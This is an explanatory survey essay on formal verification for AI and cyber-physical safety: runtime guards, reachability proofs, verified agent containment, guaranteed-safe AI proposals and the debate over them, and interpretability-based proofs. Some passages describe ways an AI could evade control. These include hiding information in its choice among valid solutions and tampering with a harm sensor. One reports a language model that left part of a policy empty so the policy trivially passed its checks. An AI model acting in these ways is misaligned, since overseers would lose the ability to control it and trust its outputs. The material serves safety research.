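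The guard did not keep every limit exactly. The load on the pilot was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g but went outside that range by fractions of a g. The guard had limited the commanded load, and the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model represented. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Fourteen scenarios can't show that such simplifications are always harmless, but the aircraft was a full-size jet, and according to Singletary and colleagues, no one had tested this kind of guard on one before.

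### Proving the whole control loop

Engineers can also try to prove that a learned controller keeps the system safe without a guard. The analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's outputs for all of them, using methods like those for safety margins. It then uses a model of the surroundings to calculate every state the system could reach by the next control step, and repeats the process from those states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys the tools for this closed-loop reachability analysis.

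Small errors grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a robot is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from its target, and at each step the controller moves it half the remaining distance. After one step, it is between 0.45 and 0.55 metres away. A tool that bounds the position and the movement separately subtracts a movement of 0.45 to 0.55 from a distance of 0.9 to 1.1, and gets 0.35 to 0.65. The calculated range grows by half at each step, so after ten steps it is over 11 metres wide, while the true range, which halves each time, is 0.2 millimetres wide. Practical tools therefore keep track of how the network's output depends on the state.

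The field has a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark systems. In one benchmark, a neural network with five layers of 20 units controls a car when the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

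Other systems were much harder. One tool took 33 seconds to prove that a drone with 12 state variables climbs to the right height and stays there. Another needed 58 minutes and had to divide the starting region into 1,024 boxes, and a third could not prove it. No tool has yet proved that a docking spacecraft's controller obeys the full safety rule for 40 seconds, although simulations suggest that it does. All the networks have at most a thousand units, and tools can analyse far larger networks in isolation.

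The results also depend on details of the model. In one aircraft benchmark, a network recommends a climb or descent and the pilot chooses the exact acceleration. For one starting speed, the tools proved that the system keeps the aircraft clear of another aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle of the recommended range, but it fails if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds, whereas a guard's proof by induction holds for any length of time. The two approaches can be combined. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its developers verified parts of its control loop and the networks that interpret its sonar images. During the mission, they also monitor the vehicle and calculate its reachable states to allow for uncertain surroundings.

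### Guarding software agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts through a framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file. The framework is ordinary software, so people can verify it even if they can't verify the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

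The PocketFlow proof treats the language model as a procedure that may return any typed action. A typed action is a structured request of one of a few fixed kinds, and PocketFlow's verified interface has four. The policy is that the agent reads files only in its workspace, uses only approved tools and takes no more than a set number of steps. The framework carries out an action if the policy permits it and otherwise rejects it, with no external effect.

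The proof first shows that a simple abstract model of the framework obeys the policy at every step of every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that each step of a detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract one in a way that preserves the policy. Induction over the steps extends the guarantee to the detailed model. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and translated the verified code into Python.

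Moon and Varshney correctly stress that a more capable model cannot weaken this guarantee, because the proof already accounts for every action the interface can express. But the guarantee covers only which actions the framework carries out. They explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on what the model's words mean. If an agent may send messages to approved addresses, a proof could show that every message goes to an approved address, but not that its contents are true. A more capable model might do more harm with the actions it is allowed.

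The guarantee also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof does not cover faults in the operating system, the Python software or the hardware, nor does it cover timing or interactions between simultaneous processes. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend isolating the agent by other means as well. A narrower interface gives a stronger guarantee. If the agent is permitted to run any command, the proof establishes almost nothing about what it can do.

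Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which caused a problem in one trial. The standard policy template had no place for the kind of effect the agent had. In the version of the process where the language model could read the framework's code, it left the relevant part of the policy empty, making that part trivially true. The policy still passed all three automatic quality checks. Moon and Varshney propose a further check for such cases. They have not yet shown that the method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

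### Mistaken measurements

A guard's protection depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the guard can hand over at 44.2 metres instead of 43.2, and the proof still holds. But if the camera system misses a cyclist completely, the guard has no gap to measure and lets the car continue.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard as the last layer of protection for systems that use large models. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a perception system should report how uncertain it is and under which conditions its answer is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, it should answer "unknown", and the guard could then treat anything unknown as an obstacle.

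This helps when the perception system detects its own difficulty, but not when it makes a confident mistake. Zheng and colleagues also suggest statistical bounds on perception errors. The guard's logic remains proved, but the guarantee for the whole car becomes statistical. A simpler remedy is to give the guard its own sensor, such as a radar, which can measure distance without telling a cyclist from a parked van. The radar can still fail, so the guarantee still rests on an assumption, but an assumption about a radar is easier to test than one about a large network.

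### The cost of caution

A guard intervenes whenever it can't show that the backup controller would succeed, even if nothing would have gone wrong. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex guard can let the main controller operate only in states from which recovery has been proved. If engineers can prove recovery for only half of the states from which it is possible, the guard blocks the other half unnecessarily. They add that guards which continually adjust commands can cause chattering, or rapid switching. Something similar happened in the F-16, which bounced slightly when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. Its guard also began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the lower limit.

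Designers can reduce unnecessary caution by checking more often, using a more accurate model or finding a better backup. Jäger and colleagues use several backup controllers and work out during operation which states each can recover from in the current context. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and when the main controller was a network trained to imitate another driver. But each improvement makes the guard more complicated, and a guard is only useful if people can still verify it. Some caution is unavoidable, since a car that might accelerate before the next check needs the extra distance.

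### When there is no safe fallback

Every guard needs a backup plan that stays safe indefinitely. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't. In Mehmood and colleagues' initial plan, all the aircraft fly in circles that don't cross. In the model they can do this forever, but real aircraft run out of fuel, so the plan only gives people time to find a better one.

Refusing an action is often a safe fallback for a software agent, but not always. If an agent has taken money from one account and the guard then blocks the payment into another, the money is in neither account. The designer can avoid this by making the transfer a single action that happens completely or not at all. There may be no such solution for a surgical robot halfway through an operation or for advice that someone has already followed.

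Black-box Simplex allows a wider choice of backups, because the backup can be a different plan at each moment and does not need a proof in advance. Some advocates of guaranteed safe AI also like it because the main controller only has to keep the system recoverable, which the guard can check over a short time. But someone has to define which states are unsafe before anyone can define which are recoverable. If no known plan leads to lasting safety, a guard cannot provide one, so the only remedy is to keep the system out of such situations.

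### Whether safe steps add up

A vehicle can fail its mission even if a guard approves every action it takes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most guards for vehicles check for immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A delivery robot might avoid every obstacle but drive so far out of its way that it can't return to its charger.

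The induction is sound here, but it preserves only the property the designer chose. The designer can fix this by adding whatever matters later to the state and to the definition of recoverable, as in the shield for the charging robot. Similarly, a guard that allows any payment of up to $100 can't enforce a total budget of $500 unless it records how much the agent has already spent.

Guarded systems can also be unsafe together. Suppose two cars drive straight towards each other at 20 m/s, each with the guard from the braking example. At a gap of 45 metres, both guards allow the cars to continue, because each guard's proof assumes that the other car is stationary. But the cars need 80 metres between them to stop, so they crash even though both proofs are correct.

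Engineers deal with this through assume–guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees something as long as its assumptions hold. The proofs combine only if each component's guarantees cover what the others assume. The two cars could share a fixed line across the road, with each guard treating the line as a wall. Neither car crosses the line, so they can't collide, and neither proof needs to model the other car's driving.

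*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems built from components at several levels. Each component has a condition that must always hold and a rule for how its state may change. The components take a joint step only if they all accept it and it meets the conditions they share. If each component accepts only changes that obey its rule and preserve its condition, and the shared conditions are strong enough at each level, the whole system meets its overall specification. The proof assistant Lean checked this theorem.

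A system in which every component always refuses can meet a specification that only forbids things, just as a car that never moves can. Gopinath therefore also wants a list of behaviours that the system must be able to produce. The theorem is about a mathematical model, and Gopinath leaves it to future work to prove that real distributed software and its effects on the outside world match that model.

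## Modelling the environment and allowing for what the model omits

The proof for the braking car assumes that the brakes can always slow it at 5 m/s² or more. This figure is part of the world model, and the proof doesn't show that it is right. It may be wrong on a wet road. Engineers can't list everything a model leaves out, but they can often cover much of it by loosening the model's assumptions.

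### Allowing for a wet road

Suppose rain may cut the braking to 3 m/s² and the guard can't tell whether the road is wet. The designer can change the model so that it promises only 3 m/s². This is an overapproximation, because it allows every stop the car could make on a dry road and many longer ones. The proof works as before, and at 20 m/s the guard must now hand over at

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² + 20.3²/(2 × 3) ≈ 70.7 metres.

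| Weakest braking the model allows | Handover distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 43.2 m |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 70.7 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 208.1 m |

The guarantee now covers every road on which the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², whatever the reason for the poor grip, and it requires no estimate of how often it rains. But on a dry road the guard takes control 27 metres earlier than necessary. To get the distance back to 43.2 metres, the car would have to slow from 72 to about 56 km/h.

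The guarantee fails if the road can be worse than the model allows. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², a car that starts braking 70.7 metres from the obstacle is still moving at about 58 km/h when it hits. The designer could allow for ice, but the car would then need 208 metres of clear road, making it of little use in a town.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. The model contains a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the car's lane and might walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. The pedestrian could then enter the lane within half a second. Even if the guard reacts instantly and brakes at 5 m/s², it must slow the car to 18 km/h before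 passing. On a street with people along both pavements, the car would have to drive this slowly the whole way. If the model assumes instead that people on the pavement stay there, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs out.

### Two proposals for AI systems in general

A car meets a limited range of situations. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed to control even AI systems more intelligent than people by proof. Their plan has three steps:

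1. An AI system learns how to do a task.
2. AI turns what the system has learned into ordinary code, together with a formal proof that the code meets a specification. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code.
3. Computers check the proof and refuse to run powerful code that lacks one.

People would have to understand only the specification and the proof checker. Proof checkers can be short, and one has only 300 lines. The deployed code would generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify.

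The plan also covers machines that act in the world. Secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check formal conditions before each action. If terrorists tried to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it, the plan would block them at each step. Without a proof of safety, the design program would not produce the virus, the synthesiser would not make its DNA and the drones would not fly.

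Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), a statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful malicious system may find.

This is right for a computer that the axioms describe exactly, though the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. It does not carry over to a world people can describe only loosely. At a gap of 60 metres, no one can prove from the wet-road model that the car can safely continue at 20 m/s, though on a dry road it can. A proof also does not stop an attacker from using something the axioms omit. A proof of impossibility holds only in the model, which limits Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that however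 intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They do list as an open problem how to bound the errors in describing a physical device mathematically.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, made the proposal broader and less absolute in 2024. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a specification relative to a world model. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computer does more work. They grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide:

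| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written, for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
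| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound, with a proof that people can read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is a search that can stop at any time and report how much it has not yet covered. The braking guard would have a verifier at level 10, a specification at level 3 and a world model that experts can audit in a minute. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody understands. Even a flawless level 10 proof about that simulator might not apply to the real world, because the simulator may not resemble it.

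Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could do the same for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest that language models could write these world models as readable programs, or that a learning system could infer a range of possible models from data. The most ambitious option is to prove that a model follows from the laws of physics, which would take immense computation.

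One of three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a guard that checks ten times a second, with ε at one in a million, the bound is 96% for one hour and 70% for ten. The formula is correct, but no proof can supply ε, so someone has to find it another way.

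Their second reply is that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But verification needs a more accurate model than an attack does, because a verifier must rule out every harmful plan and an attacker has to find only one that works. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but not a reason to think they are true.

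### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, an early critic of both papers, argued that they promise far more than verification has ever achieved. Dickson's first objection is that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. This updates Fetzer's 1988 argument, but Dickson supports it with the record of engineering.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs in the software would not cause a failure, but the guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that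 structural engineers call their results estimates, even though they model bridges in great detail.

Nora Ammann, replying for the 2024 paper, agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but defended them by pointing to overapproximation. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and correctness matters more than exactness in a safety proof. Ammann also gave the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was hard to model, but a simple substitute with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

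The example shows that a crude model can be useful, since a robot that misses one ball in ten can still win its matches. It does not show that such a model can support a guarantee. Ammann acknowledged that nobody has proved a limit on the error of the three-spring model. Ammann would deal with such errors by monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when the data no longer match the model.

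Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks formal verification is overrated, commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This goes too far, because a conditional guarantee always rests on assumptions that need checking. But monitoring may reveal a false assumption too late. A car may detect that the road is icy only when it brakes, and by then it may be too close to an obstacle to stop.

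The two sides therefore agree on what the guarantees are about. They still disagree about whether anyone can model a complicated setting in a way that is broad enough to be true but precise enough to prove something useful, and Hatfield-Dodds does not believe anyone can.

### DNA and other threats that are hard to model

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson argued that a computer would have to simulate a new virus and a human body for years to predict exactly how the virus would affect people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell with two billion atoms, and its creators had chosen a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said in a talk that a machine able to prove its DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

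Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed such a machine. His scheme uses a list of approved sequences, so it needs no predictions about biology. Another commenter also complained that Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper, which describes synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

This settles the dispute about the synthesiser, but proponents have also made the stronger claim that critics attribute to them, and that claim does require predictions about biology. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described AI design programs that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". The 2024 paper also describes an AI system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a bound.

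Ammann defended part of it with another overapproximation. To infect a cell, a virus needs a protein that interacts with one on the cell's surface. A verifier could examine every pair of viral and human surface proteins, modelling only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, without having to predict the course of a disease. It would reject the virus unless it could rule out entry for every pair. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as the wet-road guard brakes on dry roads.

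This is far easier than simulating a body, and it weakens Dickson's claim that only a complete simulation would be enough. But nobody has built it, and Ammann described the larger defence system around it as too hard for current capabilities. Each calculation would need a proved limit on its error. The test would also miss another of Dickson's examples, DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells by gene editing.

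Ammann conceded that the critics were right about conversation. Dickson pointed out that nobody could model the effects of a chatbot's answer, because the reader might post it anywhere, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

### Missing data

Even a perfect model is no use without data about the present state of the world, and Dickson observed that the 2024 paper mentions this only in a footnote. The amount of data can be very large. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

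Ammann replied that only exact predictions require complete data. This is correct, so Dickson's point fails as a general objection. The braking guard, for example, needs the gap, the speed and a lower limit on the braking, but not the temperature of each tyre. If a measurement is uncertain, the guard uses the worst value in the range.

When little is known about a system's environment, a model that covers every possibility may be too broad to prove anything useful. One commenter asked Ammann how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allows a person who reads a message to do anything would certainly be sound, but no one could use it to prove any message harmless. A tighter model would have to exclude some reactions, and nobody knows which ones can be excluded for every reader. The published discussion contains no answer.

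### Whether AI can help in time

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications, where the main difficulties are. Human experts have spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology. Dickson thought AI systems as capable as these experts would only add more hours, so the decisive help would come from superintelligent systems, after the danger had arrived. Tegmark and Omohundro had conceded that an AI system might need general human-level intelligence before it could put everything it knows into code, although they hoped a second AI system could extract the knowledge sooner.

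Ammann expected narrower tools to be enough. An AI assistant could draft part of a model, suggest changes and look for surprising consequences, while people checked the result. As evidence of rapid progress in proof, Ammann cited a rise in AI provers' success rate on one set of mathematical problems from 26% to 63% within a year. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AI systems that write a program together with its proof had success rates ranging from 27% in the language Lean to 82% in Dafny.

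Proof has since advanced even faster than the supporters expected, so Dickson's forecast now depends entirely on modelling, where the evidence is thinner. AI systems write models quickly, but a model of a power station is useful for a guarantee only if someone can establish that the real station never does anything the model excludes. That takes measurements and experience of the station as well as reasoning.

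### The demand for a demonstration

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop at which the 2024 paper took shape and declined an offer to co-author it. One of his objections in the talk was that formal tools cannot feasibly analyse the weights of large models. Ammann largely agreed, but answered that guaranteed safe AI does not require proofs about the weights. Its proofs concern what the system proposes to do, as they do for a guard.

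His other complaint is that supporters shift from closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility to advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. Ammann's reply to the critics does recommend the approach both for well-understood domains and for containing AI systems that could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers.

Ammann connects the two by keeping the dangerous system away from people. The system receives a formal problem, and only a solution that passes the verifier gets out. The system might still hide a message in its choice of solution. If 1,024 different schedules for a power grid all meet the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits of information. Ammann would therefore also like a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the right answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness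 is too strict a requirement, the designer could instead limit the number of bits that the choice can convey.

This is a coherent way to use an untrusted system, but only for problems that people can state formally. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such problems make up, and the discussion contains no estimate. If the fraction is small, companies will have a strong reason to use the same AI system without the container. Hatfield-Dodds also warned that a system that only answers questions is easy to turn into one that acts, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out each answer.

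He called the whole proposal vaporware and asked to see a working example. Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed projects that could provide one in *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post with the same title as Tegmark's talk. One was a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds thought the lock captured the whole disagreement on a small scale, and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the 2024 paper that it would fail. He wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design, the proof covers picking, and at least three copies exist. If the locks exist, experts who know the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one.

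The lock is a good test because it should be easy to model, with a few solid parts and no people inside. Even so, the bettors' discussion soon turned to what "picking" means, and whether a purpose-built device that worked in some unexpected way would count. A proof has to cover every tool an attacker might insert, so the designer faces the same choice as with the road. If the model allows only ordinary lockpicks, a new tool may defeat the lock, but no lock can pass if the model allows any force at all. A success would show that engineers can prove a useful property of a physical object against an intelligent opponent, though a lock is much simpler than a grid. A failure would be weaker evidence, because it might show only that nobody had the time or money to build such a lock.

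### Bounding the chance of harm

If the guard has a set of possibilities without probabilities, it must treat a barely credible danger like a likely one. The alternative is to weight different theories of the world by the evidence for them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true.

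Suppose a car has three theories about the road. It started with a probability for each, called the prior, and updated the probabilities as data came in. It now considers an overtaking manoeuvre:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a crash if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 9% | 2% |
| Icy | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of a crash, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.9%, which is dangerously low if the road is icy. Bengio and colleagues instead bound the risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They consider the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own. With α = 0.05, "dry" and "wet" stay but "icy" is dropped, so the bound is 2%. With α = 0.004, all three stay, and the bound is 60%.

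Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the risk people accept that the bound fails. If α is smaller than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If a theory is true, the data tend to support it. More precisely, 1 divided by its current probability never rises on average as data arrive.
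2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δp.
3. All the probabilities add up to 1, so a theory with probability δp always has more than a fraction α of the total, and the rule keeps it. The most pessimistic theory kept is then at least as pessimistic as the true one.

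If the true theory has a prior of 10% and people accept a 5% risk, α must be below 0.005. The car therefore has to keep "icy" among the theories it considers, and it should not overtake.

If the true theory is not on the list, p is zero and no α is small enough. A car that has only the theories "dry" and "wet" will assign high probability to whichever fits its data better, and may badly underestimate the danger on ice. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also reduces p. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.00000005, so the car must keep some very improbable theories, one of which will probably predict disaster. The result requires only that one of many models is right, which is a weaker assumption than that a particular model is right, but it does not remove the model gap.

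Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling game with ten options. Each option's average reward depended on ten yes-or-no facts that the player did not know, which made 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold set off an explosion and ended the game, so the player's goal conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games, a guard with α close to 0 prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. A guard with α close to 1 rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guard did about as well as one that used the simple average. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, the theorem requires an α below 0.00005, which is in the range where the guard rejects almost every action.

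The method can also help when an AI system could cheat by disabling the sensor that records harm. As long as the sensor works, the theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes the sensor to record harm" fit the data equally well. A guard with a small enough α keeps both, so if tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guard can block the system's first attempt to tamper.

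For realistic problems, the probabilities are too hard to calculate exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them. The guard would then contain a learned component, and the system it restrains might find inputs on which the estimates are wrong. The paper lists this among six open problems, which also include excessive caution and how to translate ordinary descriptions of harm into something with a probability. Four of the paper's authors, including Bengio, are now affiliated with LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop AI systems that explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. The theorem is a starting point for that work, but a usable guard still depends on solving the open problems.

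### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA has funded these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. Under the original plan of early 2024, a specially trained AI system would help build world models and produce solutions with proofs, and a "gatekeeper" would let only verified solutions through. Teams would then demonstrate this in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped the results would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

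In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading AI models had exceeded his expectations, and he thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant. The money went to the programme's software tools, which would serve computer security and hardware as well as physical systems. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

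Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds a political reason in the new thesis of May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The work begins with computer security, where an earlier American programme showed that verified components could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Teams funded by Ammann's programme will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

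Neither of the stated reasons is that world models proved infeasible, so the change does not confirm the critics' view. It does not refute that view either, because a firewall needs a much simpler model than a hospital or a city. Its inputs are digital messages, and its designers can state exactly which ones it may pass. The programme has therefore started where even Dickson expects formal verification to succeed. Physical systems such as grids and medical devices remain on its list, but the thesis leaves open how quickly the programme will expand to them. For scientific models of epidemics and the climate, the thesis suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, which would show that the model contains no contradictions but not that its predictions are accurate.

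## Bounding a network's behaviour with partial understanding

Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI needs no proofs about the weights of large models. That leaves open questions about the network itself, such as how often it is wrong or how likely it is to produce a particular dangerous output.

A loose bound on a network's behaviour is easy to prove. For example, every network is right at least 0% of the time. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any insight into how it works, but only very small networks have few enough inputs for this. Researchers disagree about whether it is practical to compute a tight bound without understanding the network.

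### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention step, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of them.

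The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number, a kind of study known as mechanistic interpretability. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and the network then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. In the list 50, 12, 7, 30, the 50 has billions of times more weight than the 30. The list 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder because the 50 has only about 53% of the total weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

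Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The explanation helps people design the program, but the argument doesn't depend on the explanation being correct, so a wrong explanation makes the bound looser but never false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation.

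One of the proofs relies almost entirely on how the network's parts fit together. For the list 50, 12, 7, 30, it checks simpler lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. Attention takes an average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can cause no more error than the worse of the two alone. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power.

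Cheaper proofs avoid even these cases. They use the explanation to group small numbers together, and assume the worst about each part of the network separately. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler lists | 95.3% | About 34 million |
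| Group small numbers together | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, without the trick described below | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The trick shows what understanding contributes. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of a sum f + g, where both parts depend on y, and g also depends slightly on z:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0 | 10 or 11, depending on z |
| y = 2 | 10 | 0 or 1, depending on z |

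The lowest value of f + g is 10. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses y = 1 for one and y = 2 for the other. If we know that z hardly matters, we can replace g with its average for each y, which is 10.5 or 0.5. The lowest value of f plus this average is 10.5, and g is never more than 0.5 below its average, so f + g is at least 10. In the transformers, this method doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

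The explanation also described some networks more accurately than others. Gross and colleagues found that proofs needing little compute tended to give tighter bounds for the networks it described more accurately, even when the proofs were equally long.

### Why small errors spoil the bound

No explanation covered everything in the networks. The table of attention weights is almost a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one, but there is a small remainder. The network calculates this table by multiplying several matrices, each with a small remainder of its own. When Gross and colleagues bounded these remainders separately and assumed that they combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

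The same happens with simple sums. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why a network's errors don't build up. If so, even a good explanation of everything useful the network does would not give a tight, short proof.

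Later work has extended the method to other networks. The transformers in the original 2024 work had no ReLUs, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that use them to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It explains the ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small areas. One can then write a proof about the curve instead of about each unit. Other researchers studied networks that had learned group operations, such as combining rotations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

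People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how a computer could, in principle, generate them. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of the first as a combination of a few "features". The proof follows this description through the network. If the description is wrong by at most e at one layer, and the next layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most K, then the error at the next layer is at most

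K·e + t,

where t is the new error that arises there. With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the bound on the error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer.

One cause of new errors is that several features affect the same unit at once. The researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Even so, the method gives useful bounds only for single layers, and the bound for the whole model is still no better than "at least 0%".

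### Estimates that assume independence

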